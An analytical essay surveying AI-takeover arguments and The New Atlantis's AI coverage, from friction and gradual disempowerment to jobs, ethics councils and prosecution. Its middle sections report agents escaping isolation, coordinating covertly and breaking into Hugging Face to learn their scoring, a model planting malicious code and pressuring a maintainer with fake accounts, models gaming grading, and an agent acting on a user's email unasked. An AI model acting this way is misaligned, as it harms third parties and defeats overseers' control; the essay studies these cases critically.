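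Elkus also quotes a second answer, from the philosopher Toby Ord, but doesn't really respond to it. Ord pointed out that hackers and scammers have already broken into important systems, stolen huge sums and caused system failures "purely via the internet". Much of modern life runs on computers that anyone with the password can control, so an AI could do a great deal without persuading anyone. Elkus could fairly reply that hackers have stolen money and data but have never taken over a country. To hold power for long, an AI would need power stations and chip factories, which for now are run by people.

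The third answer drops the plot. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a world that hands more and more decisions to machines because they are better at meeting measurable targets, until people can no longer steer it. In a related paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that governments and companies have had to take some account of ordinary people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need would shrink as machines took over the work. Boyd mentions this argument in the founding document of the AI ethics council on which Schulman sits, and worries that a series of individually rational choices could together erode institutions. One of the document's examples is Albania, where the governing party has introduced an AI "minister" to draft public contracts.

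Friction hardly slows this version, because nobody is resisting, and may even speed it up. If people are as unreliable and exasperating as Elkus says, their employers and governments have a good reason to prefer machines. But this story no longer has a villain or a date on which humanity loses, so it is not one of the stories Elkus set out to criticise. It is much closer to the slow social disruption that Schulman thought talk of apocalypse would hide.

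The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reviews Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, which argues that life on Earth will end if companies succeed in building AI smarter than people at everything. The reviewer thinks the only question worth asking about such a book is whether it is correct. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story of an AI takeover but do not offer it as a prediction, and they avoid relying on any single path to that outcome. They compare the situation to a game against a chess program, in which anyone can foresee that the program will win without being able to foresee its moves.

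This is a good answer to the complaint that the stories are implausible in detail, but a weaker one to Elkus's main point, because chess has no friction. Both players see the whole board accurately, and the pieces go where the players put them.

The two sides disagree, then, about how far greater intelligence reduces friction. Amodei accepted that friction exists in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he listed limits on what intelligence can achieve, including slow experiments, missing data and human institutions. But he expected a sufficiently capable AI to get around many of them over time. People who worry about AI also cite friction when they argue against its promoters. Boyd quotes Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, on the hope that superintelligence will cure cancer. A cure that AI found in the laboratory would still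 have to get through regulatory approval, manufacturing and negotiations over who pays. If such friction delays a cure that nearly everyone wants, it should also delay an AI's attempt to take over, which nearly everyone would oppose, unless the AI can keep people from noticing.

### Machines that nobody controls

Elkus argues that intelligence does not bring control, using a point that seems to help the other side. People cannot guarantee that machines they design will behave as they wish, and Elkus cites the literature on alignment as proof. If human brainpower cannot control "things we generally believe lack minds", Elkus reasons, it can hardly control people.

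This is sound as a general point about intelligence, but the example is of people failing to control AI, which is where the case for worry begins. A takeover requires that people lose control of the machines and that the machines then gain control over people. Elkus has conceded the first part and needs a separate argument against the second, since our difficulty managing machines doesn't show that they would have difficulty managing us. The remark would help Elkus more if it applied to the AI's own helpers, because an AI that made copies of itself or built successors would also face an alignment problem and might not be able to trust them.

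Two incidents in 2026 bear on these premises. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main goal seemed to be finding out how the evaluators would score them.

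This incident weakens the premise that an AI must work through people. The agents worked through computers and one another, and hundreds of them cooperated although their makers had meant to keep them apart. Hundreds of others apparently did not join in, so the agents may have met some friction too. But the incident does not show that they could have kept power over people who resisted, and nothing in METR's account of their motives suggests that they wanted to.

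*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes the other incident, a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute says no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how they would behave outside one.

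That is evidence that a model will try to manipulate people, which Elkus never denied. Elkus claimed that manipulation usually goes wrong, and one attempt that did no harm is as consistent with that claim as with any other. Schulman's sentence about a plausible path has held up less well. In 2023, AI agents that escaped isolation, organised themselves and attacked a real company existed only in scenarios. Agents have now done all three, although the later steps, in which machines defeat armies and governments, remain as speculative as they were.

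Christiano thinks those steps may come soon. *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell…* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) quotes him telling an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently trying to do something similar.

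Christiano's reasons concern what AI systems will come to aim at, while Elkus's concern what they could do without being stopped, so neither quite answers the other. A model that games its grading might cause problems for decades without taking over. Christiano has at least made a claim that events can prove wrong by November 2029. Elkus gives no probability or date, and it is hard to think of anything short of a takeover that would count against the essay.

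### The worried side in the journal

Since 2023 *The New Atlantis* has written more about the people who fear AI than about whether they are right. Schulman's *Open Wallets, Empty Hearts* (Summer 2024) is about effective altruism, the movement to do the most good per dollar, which has put much of its money and talent into AI safety. He notes that Yudkowsky had called in *Time* for governments to limit AI development and enforce the limits with airstrikes on rogue data centres, and that concern about safety reportedly drove OpenAI board members to fire Sam Altman. He praises the movement's work against malaria, but thinks it teaches followers to distrust their own affections and ended up as a kind of therapy for them.

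One of his arguments resembles Elkus's. No one person knows how to make a pencil, but a market can produce one by leaving decisions to the people closest to each step. Schulman concludes that a person who happens upon someone in trouble knows things that a distant planner does not. The same reasoning would count against an AI that tried to run the world from a data centre, but he does not apply it there. He also never discusses whether AI is dangerous, and a movement can be cultish and still be right about a risk. In the replies to *open wallets empty hearts linkpost*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader found the essay better informed than most criticism of the movement but complained that it raises damaging-sounding points without following them up.

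The New Atlantis' other pieces on this circle have the same emphasis. *Rational Magic* (2023), by Tara Isabella Burton, is about why a Silicon Valley culture once devoted to reason turned to mysticism. An older post described Yudkowsky and his allies as would-be "gurus of rational uplift".

R. J. Snell comes closer to the argument itself in *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024), a review of a manifesto by the entrepreneur Brendan McCord, who proposes philosophy as a middle way between pessimists and enthusiasts. In Snell's summary of McCord, effective altruists hold that even the smallest chance of extinction is unacceptable, because a small risk multiplied by an infinite loss is still infinite. Some people have reasoned that way, but Christiano's concern about a "high risk" doesn't depend on treating the loss as infinite. Snell himself thinks that neutral reason cannot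 settle the dispute and that people need a full account of the human good, preferably Aristotle's. Such an account may help people decide what to use AI for, but they can't use it to estimate how likely a takeover is, and followers of Aristotle and effective altruists presumably agree that extinction would be bad.

The magazine has given some space to people who worry about AI catastrophe, chiefly Boyd, who works for the Future of Life Institute. The council's document says that only a few technologies, such as the atomic bomb, have carried an existential risk, and that some leading AI builders openly want a superior intelligence to replace humanity. It also describes what it calls a subtler risk, that people will come to mistake the artificial for the natural. Boyd writes that an AI "would not even need to bother killing us" if it could nudge enough people into lives too isolated for raising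 families.

No essay in The New Atlantis seems to argue at length that AI might seize power, and no title in the Summer 2026 issue suggests such an argument. That issue does include an AI scenario, *The Big Drift* (2026), by Lawrence Lazarus. In it, firms adopt AI because those that hold back lose ground to those that don't, the same pressure that is supposed to drive a gradual handover of authority to AI. The machines never take charge in this story, but people lose their careers, and some end up on a basic income that covers rent and essentials but gives them no reason to get up in the morning.

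## What AI does to work, judgment and politics

Like *The Big Drift*, most of The New Atlantis's AI coverage since 2023 concerns harm from systems that work roughly as their makers intended. Meghan Houser's *AI Is a Hall of Mirrors* (2024), for example, argues that a chatbot built to please one user leaves that user alone with remixes of what people have already made. It also says AI "can't show us something truly new", which no longer holds in mathematics. In December 2026, Anthropic posted a counterexample, found by one of its models, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

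Contributors agree more about the danger of AI than about how to respond to it. Some want people to decide what AI is for before adopting it, others advise refusing it, and a few would accept it within limits.

### Pointless jobs and missing ones

Boyd's *B.S. Jobs and the Coming Crisis of Meaning* (2023) challenges a common consolation, that AI mainly threatens office jobs that their holders privately admit are useless. The anthropologist David Graeber, who drew wide attention to such jobs, also wrote about "the pleasure of being the cause", which people feel from infancy when they plan something and see it happen. Boyd feared that AI would take this pleasure from many people and concentrate it in a few.

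Boyd's explanation drew on an idea from the tech executive Peter Reinhardt. An application programming interface, or API, lets one program give instructions to another, and Reinhardt noticed that software can instruct people too. People "above the API" tell computers what to do, and people below it do what computers tell them. An Uber driver's phone, for example, chooses both the passenger and the route. Boyd expected AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human guidance, to do to dozens or even hundreds of trades what GPS had done to cab driving. A travel agent might be left with only the odd jobs that the software could not finish. Customers would lose too, because there would be no person left to hear an appeal. Boyd wanted local or even personal ownership of AI agents, so that more people would be above the API.

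Boyd's argument is weakest on useless jobs. People whose work achieves nothing get little pleasure from making things happen, so when they lose their jobs they lose pay and standing more than agency. The argument is stronger for skilled trades, though owning the agents may not be enough to protect them. Programmers now direct AI agents all day, which puts them well above the API. Yet Jarett Malouf, whose *Stack Underflow* appears on New Mexico State University's reading list *AI Op-Eds*, asks "how can I manage what I'm forgetting how to do myself?"

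Lawrence Lazarus predicts in *The Big Drift* that companies will mainly stop hiring beginners rather than dismiss people, because AI will do the routine work that beginners used to learn from.

The figures for late 2026 show no mass unemployment, and Lazarus does not predict it. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) puts unemployment at 4.0%, with hiring stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, while U.S. employers ordinarily lay off well over a million people a month. Goldman saw AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech, but it also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above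 trend.

Layoff counts are a poor test of Lazarus's prediction, however. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the counts miss junior jobs that were never advertised. Lazarus would expect hiring to stall, but hiring stalls for many reasons. A better test would be whether new graduates fare worse in the fields where AI does the most. Lazarus is also too ready to find support in any outcome. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of about 700 customer service agents, then began rehiring people in 2025 to improve quality. Lazarus takes even this as a sign that firms are finding out how few people they need.

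Boyd's claim is harder still to check, since a driver who takes orders from a phone counts as employed.

### A council on what AI is for

M. Anthony Mills of the American Enterprise Institute proposed a way to discuss such losses in *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). President Biden had just issued a long executive order on AI. Mills accepted that the government should regulate AI, but complained that regulators can ask only whether a system is safe and fair. In his view, they look for the best means to an end without asking whether the end is worth pursuing.

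His model was the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush created in 2001 under the physician and philosopher Leon Kass. The council was advisory, included philosophers, lawyers and social scientists, and let members publish their reasons for disagreeing. In its 2002 report on human cloning, every member supported a federal ban on cloning to produce children, but they split on cloning for medical research, with seven in favour and ten against.

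The precedent is less encouraging than Mills suggests, because Congress never passed the ban that the whole council wanted. A council may still improve public debate without changing the law, and Mills would probably settle for that, but he also wanted it to give policymakers advice they could act on.

No president took up the idea, so AEI announced its own council in February 2026, with Mills in charge. The journal gave the founding document, *Offloading Ourselves*, 45 pages of its Summer 2026 issue. In their note, the editors recall that Mills had made his proposal "in our pages", and write that the need for such a council "grows more urgent with every new headline". They also adopt his complaint about "thin moral questions". The note is better evidence of the journal's stance than any choice of contributors, because the editors are speaking for themselves. They commit the journal to asking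 a certain kind of moral question, but not to any policy. The journal also has ties to the document's author, Boyd, whom it has described as one of its strategic consultants.

Mills had asked for AI practitioners, mathematicians and computer scientists to serve alongside the humanists. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI Ethics Council* page promises technical experts, but lists only one professor of computer science among the nineteen members and nobody from a company that builds AI. It also says that members do not speak for the institute.

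Boyd begins with people's unease about AI. Kass had written of "the wisdom of repugnance", meaning that revulsion can alert people to something morally important before they can explain it. Boyd grants that such feelings "may provoke more than they prove", so he tells stories and asks what is troubling about them. In one, a busy pastor delivers a sermon written by AI, which is learned and well organised but falls flat. Boyd is less interested in the sermon's quality than in what becomes of a pastor who does this every week. The first premise on his list is that "you are what you repeatedly do". Preparing sermons forms the preacher, so a pastor who leaves that work to AI loses the formation too.

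Boyd applies the same thought to knowledge. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that people without AI glasses would probably be at a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage" to colleagues and rivals. Boyd contrasts this with an 1894 speech at a school for the descendants of slaves, in which Frederick Douglass described education as ennobling and as a means to freedom. AI may serve the advantage Zuckerberg has in mind very well but the education Douglass described badly. Boyd also cites a practical problem that worries Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school. People need mastery of a subject to check an AI's work, but they may never gain it if the AI does the work they would have learned from. Lazarus's companies would face this problem some years after they stopped hiring juniors.

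Boyd acknowledges AI's benefits. Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at Notre Dame, gets meals from delivery robots without asking friends, and ChatGPT writes math problems in a form her screen reader can read. Boyd wonders whether people's kindness should have made some of this help unnecessary, but admits that many readers would find it churlish to refuse it to her.

He discusses Simon alongside Calvin Alexander, a seventy-year-old prisoner in Louisiana who is nearly blind and uses a wheelchair. Two months before Alexander's parole hearing, officials cancelled it because of his score on TIGER, a system that estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. His clean record in prison made no difference. The state had designed TIGER to decide which freed prisoners most needed counselling and job training, but since 2024 it had required a good score for a hearing.

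Alexander's case is a problem for a council that puts off talk of regulation. TIGER is a simple formula, as Boyd says, and Louisiana could restore the hearings by changing a rule, without first agreeing on an account of human nature. Boyd's questions do help in deciding what should come next, though. A more accurate score would fix what went wrong if it was a bad prediction, but no score would fix it if Alexander had a right to have a person decide.

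The last part of the document is about affection. Boyd cites a study in which evaluators rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' answers. The physicians were replying to strangers on an internet forum, so the gap shows little about how doctors treat their own patients. Boyd also retells a conversation between Celeste, a twice-divorced woman of 66, and her son about her boyfriend, a ChatGPT persona named Max. She likes that Max leaves no socks on the floor and that she can turn him off. Her son thinks that people grow through disagreement, but she thinks this is true only of the young. Boyd doesn't resolve their argument. He is firmer about the businesses involved, writing that "there are no AI companions, only AI companies".

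Boyd expects the unease to fade as people get used to such things, and sees this as a reason to examine it now. But people have also grown used to things that did them little harm, such as writing, which Boyd notes Socrates feared would ruin memory. Fading unease could mean that people have stopped noticing a loss or that they have learned there was none. Stories alone cannot show which, but studies of users could help. In one that Boyd cites, Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers saw a potential for what they call "severe disempowerment", in which a user's judgment is fundamentally compromised, in one of every few thousand conversations. Milder cases came up in about one in 60.

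The journal had already printed an essay that seems to reject the whole approach, Dominic Burbidge's *AI Ethics Is Simpler Than You Think*. Its subtitle in The New Atlantis' *A More Political Science* listing says that AI is a limited tool that people can get right without first working out the meaning of life. The document also drew a quick reply from Compact. *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* treats the council's silence on regulation as a sign of tension between religious conservatives and those who want AI to advance as fast as possible. It also suggests that the document's arguments could easily support a ban on superintelligence, which would be surprising for an institute as attached to free markets as AEI. The New Atlantis reports that Boyd discussed his earlier essays on a panel with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat.

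### Preferring not to

Boyd asks people to find the reasons behind their reluctance, while the theologian Brad East tells them that they "owe no one an explanation". His *You Don't Have to Use AI* (2026) gives readers permission to decline. East's hero is Bartleby, the clerk in Herman Melville's 1853 story who answers his employer's instructions with "I would prefer not to". East had already applied the line to AI and TikTok on his blog, *Resident Theologian*.

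East's own reasons are mostly arguments against the claim that AI is inevitable and that everyone should therefore adopt it. He points out that if AI is inevitable, it doesn't need anyone's help, and that its success wouldn't make it good. Yascha Mounk had mocked the *New Yorker* writer Jia Tolentino for criticising ChatGPT without having used it, comparing her to a priest who denounces railways but has never taken a train. East replies that railways did have serious drawbacks and that one can see a car's exhaust without driving. This reply works for AI's effects on other people, but less well for judging what AI can do, because trying it is a good way to avoid mistakes about that. East also criticises the journalist Derek Thompson, who compared sceptics who had tried an early ChatGPT to someone who tried a mobile phone in 1989 and decided that today's smartphones don't work. East thinks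 that a person who had avoided phones ever since might be doing rather well.

Clayton O'Dell had made a smaller refusal three years earlier, when she was a computer science student at Notre Dame, according to the university's Technology Ethics Center. In *Why I Fired My AI Agent* (2023), she describes asking AutoGPT, an early AI agent, to find a good restaurant in Lyon with a table for two. The agent rewrote its own code when a search failed, then used her email address to book a table, which she had not asked it to do. After reading that one setting might lead the program to take actions she "would not usually authorize", she deleted everything. She objected to handing over control but was not giving up AI, since she was about to travel to France for machine learning research.

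East admits that refusing AI has drawbacks, as does living without a smartphone. But he writes as though each person were free to weigh them alone. An employee has less choice once managers assume that everyone uses AI, and a student may be competing with classmates who do. Bartleby is an awkward model because he is an employee refusing his employer's orders. His employer is too soft-hearted to throw him out and moves to another office instead. East leaves out the ending, in which the police take Bartleby to jail, where he stops eating and dies.

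Nor does refusing to use AI stop other people from using it on the person who refuses. Calvin Alexander never used TIGER.

Refusing AI is easier as a group. Boyd mentions an honours college at the University of Tulsa where, according to the philosopher Jennifer Frey, students almost never cheated with AI because they thought their own humanity was at stake in their education. Students who did the reading therefore did not fall behind. Boyd also recommends the Amish as a guide in an essay that The New Atlantis lists as *Why We Need Amistics for AI*. Amish congregations decide together which tools to allow, so members do not have to refuse alone. East's version of refusal is the hardest, and it is probably most feasible for people whose employers cannot or will not require them to use AI.

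Other writers in the journal would resist AI on wider grounds. Clare Coffey's *The Future Belongs to Those Who Resist It* is about *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. The article's subtitle praises the encyclical but faults it for dwelling on war, unemployment and oligarchy when AI threatens to turn "the human experience itself into slop".

### Prosecutors, rivals and allies

Some institutions cannot abstain from AI because their staff already use it. Andrews and McCants (2026), in *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, cite a 2024 American Bar Association report in which nearly a third of lawyers said that their offices used AI. Their example is a real case from Albuquerque, in which someone in a car shot at a sheriff's deputy. A dashboard camera recorded the gunfire but not the gunman. They write that if Claude and ChatGPT are given the news report and asked for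 a memo on what to charge, one may recommend attempted murder and the other aggravated assault. Both will probably invent facts, they add, such as footage from a body camera that did not exist.

Andrews and McCants think the errors distract from a deeper problem. A prosecutor who charges someone is using the power of the state, and must be able to show which law and which evidence justify the charge. An AI's draft comes with no record of what determined its conclusion, so an office that relies on the draft can no longer defend its own decision. They would keep AI as a tool but leave the judgment to people.

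The missing record matters more than the differing charges, which prove little because two human prosecutors might also disagree. A chatbot will readily give reasons, but Anthropic's researchers found one describing a method of addition that it had not used. People rationalise too, but a prosecutor has to answer to a judge for the stated reasons.

Requiring a human to make the decision, however, means little unless that person also has time to think. Boyd describes Maven, an American military system that uses AI to identify targets. A person approves each strike, but news reports suggest that the operator has far too little time to check the information, and Boyd concludes that the person becomes a button-pusher. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed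 about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. A prosecutor with a hundred files and a fluent draft for each could also have too little time to judge each case.

Robert Bellafiore's *Eat Your AI Slop or China Wins* (2025), which The Free Press reprinted, is also about speed. Bellafiore adapts the "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. One country arms itself as a precaution, its neighbour sees a threat and does the same, and both end up in more danger. In Bellafiore's "technological security dilemma", a country can either develop AI as fast as possible and harm its own people, or hold back and leave itself vulnerable to a less scrupulous rival. He takes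 the rivalry seriously and does not dismiss Silicon Valley's warnings about China as mere lobbying. If the dilemma holds, he argues, the optimists' case for AI hardly matters, because America would have to race even if AI brought mass unemployment and left people helpless without ChatGPT.

This challenges the journal's other writers who want time to think, but it applies to some uses of AI much more than others. Jervis thought the dilemma eases when countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Similarly, a government could keep AI companions away from children without weakening its army. Civilian and military uses are not fully separate, since ordinary customers help pay for the models that armies also want, but there is still room for many limits.

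China may also be more cautious than the dilemma implies. Bellafiore quotes Palantir's Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, who write that America's adversaries "will not pause" for debates about such technology. But in November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Two months earlier, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The race continues, but both governments evidently think they can talk while they compete. Bill Drexel's *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* (2025) suggests that Americans are worrying about the wrong race and should look at what AI will do for genetic engineering.

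Any limits would need political backing, and John Ehrett (2026) explains in *The Tech–Trad Alliance* why social conservatives have struggled to provide it. He recalls the technology executives who stood behind Donald Trump at his second inauguration. The investor Katherine Boyle then proposed a partnership between technology and the family, in which remote work and cheaper education would help parents. A year later, Ehrett considered the alliance over because online gambling was spreading, access to abortion pills had grown, and the government was pressing ahead with AI against the wishes of the public. He thinks the collapse was inevitable because the two sides have incompatible ideas of what a person is.

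That may be too strong, since business and religious conservatives shared a party for decades without agreeing on such things. Ehrett is right about the public, though. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties. But Compact notes that calls for a moratorium now come mainly from the left, where Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support a pause on data centres. Social conservatives who want more than a discussion of human nature may have to vote with them.
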